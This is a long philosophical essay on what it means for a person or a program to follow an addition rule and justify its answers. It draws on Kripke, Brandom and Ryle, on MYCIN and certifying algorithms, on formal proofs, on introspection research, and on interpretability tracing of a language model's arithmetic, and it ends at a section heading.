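The adder with the broken carry wire shows 31 for 36 + 59, so it is faulty as an adding circuit. But 31 is also the remainder when the correct sum, 95, is divided by 64, and some circuits are designed to give such remainders. If a customer had ordered one of those, the broken circuit would be in order, and a sound wire that let it show 95 would be the fault. An engineer therefore can't tell whether the circuit is faulty just by testing whether the wire conducts.

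People who use a calculator seldom doubt that it adds, because its designers intended it to. Kripke contrasts it with an object that just fell from the sky, which is much like the accidental calculating machine. But the designers' intentions don't answer the sceptic, because he asks what anybody, including the designers, means by "add". Burgess remarks that you can't ask a machine whether it is multiplying or nultiplying. You can ask a person, who will say "multiplying", but then the sceptic can ask what makes that word mean multiplication. The same problem would arise if a machine could reply, because its explanation would be another output that the sceptic could reinterpret.

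Some philosophers think that nature can set standards without a designer. On Ruth Millikan's view, a heart has the function of pumping blood because ancestors' hearts were selected for doing so, and a heart that fails to pump malfunctions. Burgess rejects this account of hearts, arguing that a Darwinian can say what a heart does but not what it is for. Even if Millikan is right about hearts, it is hard to see how selection could favour multiplication over nultiplication, because our ancestors never encountered a number on which the two operations differ.

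### What she would have said

Another reply appeals to the answers the woman would have given, as well as those she gave. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if someone did. Similarly, she may mean plus because she is disposed to answer with the sum, and would have said 125 if anyone had asked her for 68 + 57 last year. Philosophers call this view dispositionalism, and it seems to rule out the original quus immediately.

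Kripke's first objection is that a person's dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that she would die before taking them in, and the sceptic can define a version of quus that differs from plus only for those numbers. The philosopher Simon Blackburn replied that a glass on earth is also disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian answered that the glass would be the same sort of object when it arrived, whereas a person who could add numbers of any length might need a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she would also beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, but we wouldn't conclude from this that she has the potential to be world champion.

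The second objection concerns mistakes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Smith regularly forgets to carry and answers 28 to 19 + 19. If he means by "+" whatever function he is disposed to compute, then 28 is right by his own rule, and he can't make this mistake. A dispositionalist could point out that Smith would change his answer to 38 if someone went through the columns with him. This improves the account, since a teacher would look for the same thing. But a bad argument might persuade another pupil to change 38 to 28. Only someone who already knows the answer can say that Smith has corrected himself and the other pupil has been misled, so the difficulty about malfunctions returns.

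Kripke also objects that a disposition concerns what she will answer, while what she means by "+" concerns what she should answer. Few philosophers deny that a word's meaning makes some uses correct and others incorrect, but many deny that it also puts the speaker under an obligation.

Kripke, writing on Wittgenstein's behalf, proposes that we stop looking for a fact about the individual. People say that Jones means addition when his answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in simple sums, and when his wrong answers look like slips in the same procedure. By this standard, answering 28 to 19 + 19 is a slip, but answering 5 to 68 + 57 is too bizarre to be one. Boghossian and others object that this proposal undermines itself, because if there are no facts about what a rule requires, there are also none about whether people follow the rules for saying that Jones means addition.

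In *Wittgenstein*, the second volume of a commentary on the *Investigations*, Baker and Hacker (2009) maintain that Kripke's reading has no adequate basis in Wittgenstein's writing. John McDowell objects more specifically in *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule* (1984) that the paradox in section 201 arises only for someone who thinks understanding a rule always means interpreting it, a thought Wittgenstein rejects in the same section. For example, a traveller who grew up with signposts sees one and turns right without first deciding how to read it. McDowell also warns against the opposite error of treating understanding as nothing more than trained reactions that happen to match, since there would then be no sense in which the traveller could go wrong.

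This is a good description of how people go by signposts, but it won't satisfy the sceptic, who wants the standard explained to somebody who doesn't yet share it. If that demand is unreasonable, as McDowell thinks, people can still use ordinary evidence that somebody is adding. That evidence is never proof, and it includes more than right answers, since a teacher also watches what a pupil does with an answer.

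### A parrot that says "red"

Wilfrid Sellars, in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), held that when we say someone knows something, we place her state in "the logical space of reasons", the space of "justifying and being able to justify what one says", rather than only describing it. A thermometer may show the temperature as reliably as any person could report it, but the person can also say why her report deserves belief, for example, that she has just read a good thermometer in the shade. Sellars applied this even to a remark such as "this is green", which he thought expresses knowledge only if the speaker understands that her saying so in good light is a reliable sign that the thing is green.

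Robert Brandom developed this idea in *Making It Explicit* (1994), using the example of a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot might be as accurate as a human being. But a human speaker also knows that a red thing is coloured, that being scarlet is a reason to call it red, and that being green all over is a reason not to. The parrot doesn't connect its squawk to any reasons or consequences. Brandom concludes that having a concept such as "red" largely consists in being able to use these connections.

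He describes the connections in terms of commitment and entitlement. A commitment is what a speaker takes on by making a claim, including whatever follows from it, even if she has not thought of it. An entitlement is her right to make the claim, which she has if her grounds for it are good enough. The pupil who says that 36 + 59 is 95 commits herself to saying that 95 − 59 is 36, that 59 + 36 is 95, and that a customer who spends 36 pence and 59 pence will get 5 pence change from a pound. Her column working entitles her to the claim. A classmate who guesses 95 takes on the same commitments without any entitlement.

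Suppose the pupil later writes that 95 − 59 is 46. This claim is incompatible with her earlier one, which for Brandom means that commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. Until she finds the mistake and withdraws the 46, her classmates have reason not to rely on her figures. Each of them keeps a kind of score of what the others are committed to and entitled to.

A calculator that shows 95 and then wrongly shows 46 for 95 − 59 has not contradicted itself in this way, because it wasn't committed to anything. A shopkeeper who reads a price off the calculator is committed, and has to return the difference if the price was wrong.

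An engineer could, however, add the connections one at a time. A parrot could learn to say "coloured" after "red", and a calculator could print a subtraction such as 95 − 59 = 36 under every sum. If each added connection is a fixed response, the original doubt applies to it too. But the more connections there are, the harder it becomes to produce them all without the concept, since they have to fit together in cases that nobody has prepared. The sceptic will still be able to invent a deviant system of inferences to match quus. Brandom's standard doesn't refute him, but it gives people much more to examine than a column of answers.

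### Where reasons run out

Each reason a person gives can be questioned in turn, but Wittgenstein accepts that reasons run out. The pupil says that 36 + 59 is 95 because 6 and 9 are 15 and she carried the one. If someone asks why 6 and 9 are 15, she can count on her fingers. If he then asks why counting gives the sum, she may have nothing more to say. Wittgenstein says that his own reasons for continuing a pattern as he does will soon give out and that he will then act without any. In section 217 of *Philosophical Investigations*, he compares the end of justification to bedrock that turns back his spade, where he is inclined to say, "This is simply what I do."

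Lewis Carroll showed why more reasons would not help in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). Achilles has two premises: things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. He concludes that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts the premises but not the conclusion, so Achilles asks him to accept a third premise, that if the first two are true then the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts this too but still does not draw the conclusion. Achilles then needs a fourth premise to connect the first three to the conclusion, then a fifth, and so on without end. Hackett, in *Kripke and the tortoise*, reads the dialogue as anticipating Wittgenstein's and Kripke's worries about rules.

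A Tortoise at school could do the same with addition. He would accept that one must carry when a column comes to 10 or more, and that this column comes to 15, and still ask why he should carry. His teacher has no further fact to give him. The Tortoise lacks the ability to apply the rule, which he can acquire only by practice.

If every reason needed a further reason, nobody would ever have justified anything. People expect a speaker to meet only challenges that have some point. Wittgenstein notes that even if doubt is possible in some circumstances, it doesn't follow that anybody does doubt, or even could. In Brandom's account too, a speaker may be entitled to a claim by default until someone has grounds for questioning it, so the pupil can fairly say that everybody knows 6 and 9 are 15.

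The pupil gave several reasons before she ran out, and she can still recognise a slip in how she counted on her fingers. A critic may say that once she has run out of reasons she is no different from the adding circuit, since both just do what they do. They may be alike at that one step. But if she had answered "this is simply what I do" when first asked why 95, she would have given no justification.

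### Calculating without being able to say how

Skilled people often can't explain what they do, and small children can add before they can say why their method works. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle used such cases to distinguish knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. He argued against the view that acting intelligently means first consulting a rule and then applying it. A person can consult a rule intelligently or stupidly, and if doing it intelligently required her to consult a further rule, she could never begin.

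Ryle describes a boy who learns chess by watching others play and noticing which of his own moves they accept. The boy may be unable to state the rules, but he knows how to play, because he makes the permitted moves, avoids the forbidden ones, and objects when his opponent breaks a rule. Wittgenstein mentions calculating prodigies who get the right answer but can't say how. He asks whether we should say that they don't calculate, and adds only "A family of cases", meaning that the things people call calculating need not share any single feature.

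These examples show that someone can follow a rule without being able to put it into words. They don't show that giving right answers is enough to follow a rule, because Ryle's boy also recognises illegal moves. A prodigy who saw nothing wrong with 31 as the answer to 36 + 59 would be much stranger than one who merely can't describe her method. And a prodigy who can't say why her answer is right hasn't justified it, although anyone else can do so with pencil and paper. Someone can therefore calculate an answer without being able to explain it.

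Wittgenstein also imagines children who each calculate in their own way by obeying an inner voice. He says this would be more like composing music. Someone who waits for inspiration cannot teach her technique to others or require them to go on as she does. The prodigy's sums are different, even if she too relies only on a feeling, because other people can do the same sums and tell her when she is wrong.

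### Could one person do it alone?

All these pupils have teachers, but philosophers disagree about whether a pupil needs one. Malcolm argues that, for Wittgenstein, rules exist only within a community whose members largely agree about how to apply them. Baker and Hacker reject this "community view". The two sides disagree about whether somebody alone since birth could ever have started doing arithmetic, though both accept that a shipwrecked sailor could go on doing it by himself.

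In the first edition of their commentary, from which Malcolm quotes, Baker and Hacker hold that a rule and the acts that accord with it are internally related. They mean that writing 1002 after 1000 is part of what "+2" is, so 1004 wouldn't become correct even if most people wrote it. They agree that following a rule is a practice, but they think a practice requires regular action on many occasions, not many people. It must be possible to teach the practice to somebody else, even if nobody has ever done so.

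Malcolm replies that he isn't proposing to decide correct answers by vote. A driver at a signpost doesn't ask other motorists which way it points, but if drivers constantly disagreed about which way to turn, signposts would be useless. He quotes an example from Wittgenstein's 1939 lectures, in which people multiply thousand-digit numbers and, after a certain point, keep getting different results however often they check. Wittgenstein asked whether there would be a right result, and said "This has ceased to be a calculation". On this view, answers can be correct or incorrect only if people generally agree in their results, though their agreement isn't what makes a particular answer correct.

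Malcolm's main argument comes from section 202, where Wittgenstein says that "to think one is obeying a rule is not to obey a rule." Malcolm argues that someone who has never met another person cannot draw this distinction, because whatever seems right to her will count as right. A defender of Baker and Hacker could describe a lifelong castaway who cuts a notch for each of her goats. When she finds one more notch than goats, she counts again, discovers that she cut two notches for one goat, and smooths one over. She seems to have treated the extra notch as a mistake. Malcolm would presumably answer that nothing makes her second count a check on the first rather than just another thing she did.

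The textual evidence leans towards Malcolm but is not decisive. In a passage Malcolm quotes, Wittgenstein imagines a caveman who draws a regular pattern on the wall for his own amusement, and says that we do not call this acting according to a rule just because we could state a rule for it. Wittgenstein grants that he can give himself a rule, but asks whether it is a rule only because it is analogous to what people call a rule in dealing with each other. The word "analogous" leaves open the possibility that the castaway follows a rule, and Malcolm allows that a rule can exist in something analogous to a human practice.

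The dispute matters less than one might expect for judging a pupil or a machine, since both sides hold that others must be able to learn a genuine technique and tell when someone applies it correctly. A program that has learned from human writing also isn't much like a castaway, because it has had plenty of contact with what a community has written, although this may not be the same as taking part in the community's practices.

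### Six abilities to look for

The philosophers' requirements suggest six abilities that an observer can test in a child or a machine. Parts of this list go beyond anything the philosophers say, in order to turn their requirements into something an experimenter can check. No finite set of tests, whether of machines or of human beings, would satisfy Kripke's sceptic.

The list's main addition is that a pupil with good grounds for her answer should stand by it when nobody has shown her to be wrong. Brandom's account implies that she should give up a claim once she has lost her entitlement to it. But if every objection in a test were sound, a pupil who gave up her answer whenever anyone objected would also pass. To find out whether she is responding to reasons, the examiner must sometimes object to a right answer without giving a reason. Experimenters now test language models this way too. The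 list also requires the pupil to be able to teach the method herself, whereas the philosophers require only that it be teachable.

| Ability | Example with 36 + 59 = 95 | Who requires it |
|---|---|---|
| State the ground of an answer | She shows the columns, or adds 30 to 50 and 6 to 9 | Sellars and Brandom, for knowing and asserting; Ryle does not require it for skill |
| Apply it to new cases | She does 47 + 38, and sums longer than any in her exercises | Wittgenstein |
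| Recognise a mistake as a mistake | She sees that 31 must be wrong without waiting for the teacher | Wittgenstein; Ryle's chess player shows it too |
| Withdraw when shown wrong, and stand firm when not | She gives up 85 when someone points out the missing carry, and keeps 95 when someone merely insists on 85 | Withdrawing follows from Brandom's account; standing firm is the list's own test |
| Teach another | She shows a classmate how to carry, and corrects him when he forgets | Wittgenstein, and Baker and Hacker, require that the method be teachable; that she can teach it is the list's own test |
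| Accept what follows from what one has said | She agrees that 95 − 59 is 36, and withdraws one claim if she has said otherwise | Brandom |

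## Can a program print out the reasons for its own answers?

Long before language models, programmers wrote programs that could answer the question "why?". One of the first was MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford developed in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections and the drugs to treat them. It was an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice by applying rules collected from human experts.

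Each of MYCIN's rules has conditions, a conclusion, and a number for how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. Under one rule, if an organism is round and gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), there is strongly suggestive evidence, rated 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*. MYCIN works backwards from conclusions to conditions. To identify an organism, it finds the rules that could identify one and checks their conditions by applying other rules or asking the doctor.

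### WHY and HOW

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the doctor types WHY, MYCIN prints that the answer will help determine the organism's category, followed by the rule it is trying to apply. It has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. Under this rule, those facts strongly suggest the bacterial family Enterobacteriaceae if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY again, and MYCIN prints that it needs the category to work out the organism's identity.

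HOW works in the other direction, tracing a conclusion back to its basis. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, the program cites another rule. When he asks how it established the staining result, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question he answered.

MYCIN can print out the reasons for its answers because it keeps a record of its steps as it runs, which programmers call a trace. The trace is a tree of goals, and under each goal MYCIN lists the rules it tried, whether they succeeded, and why any of them failed. The WHY command moves up the tree and the HOW command moves down. The rules are built from 60 basic elements, each with an English template, so the program can turn any rule into readable English.

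MYCIN's explanation is faithful by design because the program displays the same rule that it applied. If somebody edits that rule, both the advice and the explanation change.

A faithful trace can still mislead its reader. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey 1982) mentions a rule that applies only if the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition is there for screening, because the rule writers assumed that children are not alcoholics, but a reader would naturally take it as part of the evidence. The trace also gives no medical reason for the order of MYCIN's questions. That order depends partly on how the rule writers arranged the conditions in each rule, for reasons they did not record, and partly simply on the rules' numbers.

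### The tetracycline rule

Clancey worked on GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students, and was surprised by how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student. His best-known example is the rule "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline". MYCIN could cite the rule, but the system did not contain the medical reason for it, which is that tetracycline, a common antibiotic, settles in a child's developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth.

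Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls that the rule puzzled him soon after he joined the project in 1975. He knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct. This later article gives the age limit as 7, not 8. MYCIN would have printed either number, or even a rule that forbade the drug to everyone over 8. Only someone who knows about the teeth can tell that such a rule is wrong.

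MYCIN's trace explains what caused the program's advice, but it justifies the advice only to someone who already accepts the rules. Clancey uses "explain" and "justify" as synonyms, though his example clearly shows the difference.

One could object that Clancey asks more of MYCIN than of people, who can't justify everything they believe either. Clancey grants much of this. When he and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or produced a rationale slowly and tentatively. He also points out that a justification has no natural end, since justifying the tetracycline rule soon leads to the theory of chemical bonds. An explanation satisfies a student when it reaches something she already accepts, such as that people don't want black teeth. It can satisfy her even when it is false. Medical students learned that low glucose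 in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis by picturing bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have discredited this explanation, but it still helps students remember the rule.

MYCIN, however, contains no reason for the rule itself, which limits what it can do as well as what it can print. Clancey observes that an expert can break a rule in a difficult case because he can reason about what justifies it. A doctor who knows that the danger is stained teeth might give tetracycline to a child who would otherwise die. MYCIN can't compare those two harms, because the rule mentions neither stained teeth nor the risk of death.

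### Keeping the programmer's reasons

William Swartout tried to build a program that could give such reasons. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) compares an expert system to someone who bakes a good cake from a recipe without knowing why the baking powder is there. The people who write an expert system reason about what it should do, but they leave out any record of their reasoning because the program runs well without one.

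Swartout's test case was a program, developed at MIT, that advised doctors on doses of digitalis. This drug strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but a dose only slightly too large is poisonous. Too much calcium in the blood adds to the danger, so the program reduced the dose for patients with high calcium. It could explain this step by translating its own code into English, saying that it set "the factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia to 0.75". The statement was faithful to the code, but it left out what calcium has to do with digitalis. In informal trials in 1979, Swartout found that medical students and doctors who used the program asked for such reasons. One of them wanted to know why it recommended a temporary reduction in the dose.

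A programmer could simply write a reason beside each step for the computer to display. But then someone may change the step and forget the text, and the explanation will no longer be true. Swartout instead had a second program write the adviser and keep a record of its work. This program, the core of XPLAIN, draws on two bodies of knowledge:

- The domain model contains medical facts. For example, digitalis, high calcium and low potassium each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can cause a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat.
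- The domain principles are general methods. One is that if some finding adds to a drug's dangerous effect, the adviser should check for that finding and reduce the dose if it is present.

XPLAIN starts from the goal "Administer Digitalis" and breaks it into smaller goals. When it reaches the goal of anticipating toxicity, it searches the facts for findings that fit the principle. It finds high calcium and low potassium, writes a check for each, and saves the facts that led to it. A doctor who asks why the adviser needs his patient's potassium level will read that low potassium and digitalis both increase the same danger, so the adviser reduces the dose when potassium is low. If he then asks about calcium, he gets a shorter answer that points out the analogy with potassium.

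This answer accurately reflects how the check got into the program, and it gives a medical reason that the doctor can dispute. But XPLAIN's reasons stop at the domain model. It cannot explain why low potassium affects the heart's rhythm, because the model contains only an arrow from one to the other. If the adviser needs numerical weights, XPLAIN prompts the developer for them instead of working them out. Swartout moved the point where the reasons stop to a much better place, but people must still say whether the facts in the model are true.

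Clancey later doubted that adding more reasons would be enough. In the 1970s he had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". By 1993 he thought it contained only the researchers' representations of what three doctors knew. He now held that knowledge is knowing how to live in a community, and that a medical student should learn where a classification of diseases came from, how people settle disagreements about it, and when it misleads. This is close to Wittgenstein's view that rules belong to a practice, although Clancey reached it by trying to teach from a list of rules.

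### Answers that come with a certificate

In mathematics, a program can sometimes justify its answer without explaining how it found it. It returns a short piece of evidence that anyone can use to check that the answer is right. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues call this evidence a certificate in *Certifying Algorithms* (2010).

Suppose someone wants to know whether any whole number above 1 divides both 36 and 59. If a program just prints "no", she has to trust it. A certifying program also prints:

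11 × 59 − 18 × 36 = 1

She can work out that 11 × 59 is 649 and 18 × 36 is 648, so the equation is true. Any whole number that divides both 59 and 36 must also divide 11 × 59 and 18 × 36, and therefore their difference, which is 1. The only whole number that divides 1 is 1, so 59 and 36 have no common factor above 1.

A similar certificate works when the answer is larger. For 36 and 60, a program could return 12 as the greatest common factor, with the equation 2 × 36 − 60 = 12. Any common factor of 36 and 60 must also divide 2 × 36 − 60, so none can be greater than 12. The user must also check that 12 divides both numbers, because a similar equation can produce a number that doesn't. For example, 4 × 36 − 2 × 60 = 24, but 24 divides neither 36 nor 60.

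The equation proves that the answer is correct to anyone who follows the argument, whether or not the program is reliable. The user doesn't need to know that every pair of numbers has such a certificate, but McConnell and colleagues insist that she must be able to understand why the certificate proves the answer. Someone who can't follow the argument has to take the equation on trust, along with the answer.

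The equation does not show how the program found it. One program might use Euclid's method, dividing 59 by 36, then 36 by the remainder, and so on until the remainder is 1, and then work back through the divisions to get 11 and 18. Another might go through the multiples of 59 until it reached one that was 1 more than a multiple of 36. The eleventh, 649, is the first that fits, so both programs would print the same line. A third could have copied the line from a table. The certificate would not help an engineer find out why one of these programs was slow. And if a faulty program printed 17 in place of 18, the user would rightly reject the certificate, although the answer "no" would still be correct.

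Mehlhorn and his colleague Näher began to use certificates in a widely used library of programs after one of its programs gave a wrong answer. The program tested whether a network of points and lines can be drawn without any lines crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent them a drawing, without crossings, of a network for which the program had answered "no". The method was correct, but the programmer had made a mistake in implementing it, which took Mehlhorn and Näher several days to find. They decided that a program "should justify (prove) its answers" in a way that users can easily check. When the corrected program answers "no", it identifies a part of the network that has one of two patterns, and a short proof shows that neither pattern can be drawn without crossings.

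McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms, but many problems still lack one. It is hard to see what could serve as a certificate for MYCIN's advice, because MYCIN's evidence only makes a diagnosis likely.

### A proof too long to read

Certificates are useful only if somebody can check them. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, but no human being could check the whole proof. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any map on a flat surface so that no two countries sharing a stretch of border have the same colour.

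In their proof, Appel and Haken supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. They drew up a list of arrangements of countries, at least one of which must occur in that map. They then showed that none can occur in it, because a map containing any of them could be coloured with four colours if every smaller map could. So no map needs five colours. The online article *Four color theorem* gives the length of the list as 1,834 arrangements, later reduced to 1,482, and the computer time as over a thousand hours. The argument that the list leaves nothing out took more than 400 pages.

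Appel and Haken wrote that even mathematicians of the day who had not followed the work leading up to the proof were "rather dismayed" by it. In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the proof raised a philosophical problem. Mathematicians had expected a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person can go through it and see that each step follows. Nobody can survey this one, so those who accept it rely partly on evidence that the computers ran properly. According to a summary on the website Missing Chapters, Tymoczko argued that this gave mathematicians a new, empirical kind of knowledge.

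Appel and Haken had worked out what the computer had to show and why that would prove the theorem, unlike Wittgenstein's people with the sealed calculating machines, who can only see which readings come true. Appel and Haken depended on experience only for their confidence that the computer had made no mistakes. People depend on experience in the same way for long handwritten proofs, because they trust their memories and their colleagues. Researchers also repeated the computer's part of the proof with different programs on different machines.

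Another complaint is that a computer's proof may not explain why a result is true, even if the computer made no mistakes. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many prime numbers by showing how to find a new one from any list: multiply the primes on the list, add 1, and take a prime factor of the result. This shows the reader why the primes never end. A check of 1,834 cases gives much less insight of this kind. In *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, Thomas discussed a newer proof but still wrote that the result was "not yet fully understood".

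### Proofs that a machine checks

Mathematicians can guard against mistakes in a long proof by making it formal. They write the theorem and every step in a precise language, and a program called a proof checker tests whether each step follows by fixed rules. McConnell and colleagues cite a formal proof of the four-colour theorem from 2008. The checker can be much simpler than the program that found the proof, so people can examine it more thoroughly. They still depend on a computer to run properly, as Tymoczko said, but they don't have to trust the program that found the proof.

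Formal proofs have become more important now that language models write mathematics. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, propose them as a remedy for the models' unreliability. Models also write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, but OpenAI acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such research proofs are hard to confirm without expert review. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results from one of its models with proofs in Lean, a widely used formal language and checker. In Lean, "sorry" stands in for a step that has not yet been proved, and Quartz (2026) reported that these proofs did not use it.

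On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by a model that it had not made public. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they fall into 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after someone found a sign error in a proof, and revised 14 others. A checker catches such errors in fully formal proofs. For the remaining main results, readers had only the written argument, and OpenAI warned that some of these could contain problems.

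Even a fully checked proof guarantees only the formal statement. Someone who wants to prove that 36 and 59 have no common factor above 1 might type 59 instead of 1. Lean would accept a proof that they have no common factor above 59, which is true but trivial, since no larger number divides 59. A person has to compare the formal statement with the intended claim, and in research mathematics this may require checking long chains of definitions.

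The guarantee also doesn't mean that the reader understands the proof. Formalising a proof can force people to understand why it succeeds, but a reader who receives a finished proof from a model has not done that work. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the mathematicians who advised OpenAI called the release the start of a process, because people still need time to understand the results and connect them with existing mathematics.

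A Lean proof also doesn't describe the system that found it. OpenAI published shortened summaries of the model's reasoning for 10 of the 372 groups. It did not name the model or publish its prompts, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The same finished proof could come from a model that worked it out step by step, adapted an argument in its training text, or tried hundreds of ideas and kept only one.

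A trace can therefore explain how a program reached an answer without justifying the answer, as MYCIN's did, and a certificate can do the reverse. A program can do both if the steps it takes are themselves good reasons for the answer. If it tests 36 and 59 by Euclid's method and prints each division as it goes, the printout records what the program did and also proves the answer, as the pupil's column working does for 95.

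## When people and language models explain how they did a sum, is the account true?

A pupil who adds in columns leaves a written record of what she did. If she adds 36 and 59 in her head, her teacher can only ask how she got 95, and her account may be wrong even though her answer is right. Psychologists have found that people often misreport how they reached an answer or a choice, so a language model that does the same is making a mistake that people make too.

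### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, report an experiment that passers-by took for a consumer survey. Interviewers asked 52 people which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone said no when asked directly whether it could have affected their choice.

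In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered questions such as "name a detergent". Some had learned the pair "ocean" and "moon", which was meant to make them think of the brand Tide. On average, such pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answer from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box. When the researchers suggested the word pairs as a cause, about a third agreed, but these reports were unreliable. For some questions nobody reported an influence, and for another the number of students who reported one was more than twice the number probably influenced.

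Nisbett and Wilson also discuss a problem that the psychologist Norman Maier set people in 1931. They had to tie together the ends of two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. After people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set one cord swinging as he walked past. They then typically took less than 45 seconds to tie a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum. Many said that the idea had just dawned on them, and a professor of psychology described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even when Maier pressed them, fewer than a third mentioned his hint. Before swinging the cord, Maier had shown some of them a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord. All of these people credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

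Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people asked why they made a choice name a plausible cause instead of observing the real one. People's answers are right when the real cause is also the obvious one. On this view, people lack privileged access to the causes of their choices, meaning that an outside observer with the same behavioural evidence could know as much about those causes as they can.

These experiments don't show how often people are wrong in everyday life, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected mistakes. Philosophers also disagree about what the stocking experiment shows. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of it are wrong about what we should expect introspection to reveal. For instance, a shopper might know what she thought as she looked at the last pair without knowing that its position had affected her thought.

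### Asking people about their sums

People make similar mistakes when they explain how they did arithmetic. In 1998 the psychologists Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern reported that children used a shortcut before they said they were using it. The children did problems of the form *a* + *b* − *b*, such as 18 + 5 − 5, where the answer is always the first number. Some began to answer too quickly to have added and subtracted, but still said they had. Kirk and Ashcraft found in 2001 that asking people for their strategies can also change those strategies. A pupil who remembers that 6 and 9 make 15 might start counting up from 9 if an adult seems to want a method.

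Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, reply to the sceptics by explaining when such reports are reliable. They assume that people can report what they are attending to, which is held in short-term memory. If the pupil thinks aloud and says "fifteen, carry one", she is reporting what is on her mind. If her teacher asks later, she has to retrieve it, and a few seconds of other work, such as counting down in sevens, can make her forget it. If she never attended to it, she has nothing to retrieve and can only infer what she must have done. Ericsson and Simon think this explains the inaccurate reports that critics cite.

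People can't report some steps even while doing them. A person who recalls her mother's maiden name usually can't say how she did it, and neither can a pupil who knows 6 + 9 from memory. Ericsson and Simon explain that practice removes intermediate steps from attention, leaving only the result. They also hold that thinking aloud changes a person's thinking only if the instructions make her attend to something she would otherwise ignore. That would explain why questions about strategy disrupt the thinking of people who are just remembering answers.

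They also read Maier's experiment differently. The people who failed to report the hint had all described the solution as coming in a single step. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats this debate as typical of the polarised positions on introspection, but both sides think that people often infer their own mental processes. Ericsson and Simon add that people sometimes remember them.

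Ericsson and Simon also suggest how to tell remembering from guessing. Suppose an experimenter asks someone whether they broke a problem into smaller goals. "Yes" is weak evidence, because anybody could say it. A list of specific goals is better evidence, provided it agrees with other signs of how the person solved the problem. That condition matters for arithmetic, because anyone who knows column addition can list its steps for a sum they did another way.

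### Tracing a sum inside a language model

Researchers can inspect every number in a language model's computation, which nobody can do with a pupil's brain, but the numbers are hard to interpret. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published two papers on this problem. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024.

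A model of this kind has many layers. In each, a process called attention brings in information from earlier words, and a bank of simple units called neurons works on it. A single neuron may respond to many unrelated things, so a list of active neurons explains little. The researchers instead draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that led to one particular output:

1. They train a second network to imitate the neurons' work. It is made of 30 million units called features, of which a few hundred are active at a time. Many respond to something that people can name, such as Texas, or a number ending in 6.
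2. They run this stand-in on one prompt. They copy the original model's attention and add corrections for whatever the stand-in gets wrong, so that its output on that prompt matches the original's exactly.
3. They draw each active feature as a point, with arrows to the later features and outputs that it affects. The size of an arrow is *a* × *w*, where *a* is how active the first feature is and *w* is the strength of the connection. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input.
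4. They remove the points and arrows that contribute little, group features that play similar roles, and label the groups by hand.
5. They return to the original model and change the activity of one group, often to the negative of its usual value. If the graph is right, the later features and the answer should change as it predicts.

The fifth step is necessary because the stand-in could reach the same answer by a different route.

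To find out what the addition features respond to, the researchers gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and marked on a square grid which sums activated each feature. A feature for totals near 92 appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 appears as a regular pattern of dots.

### Near 92 and ending in 5

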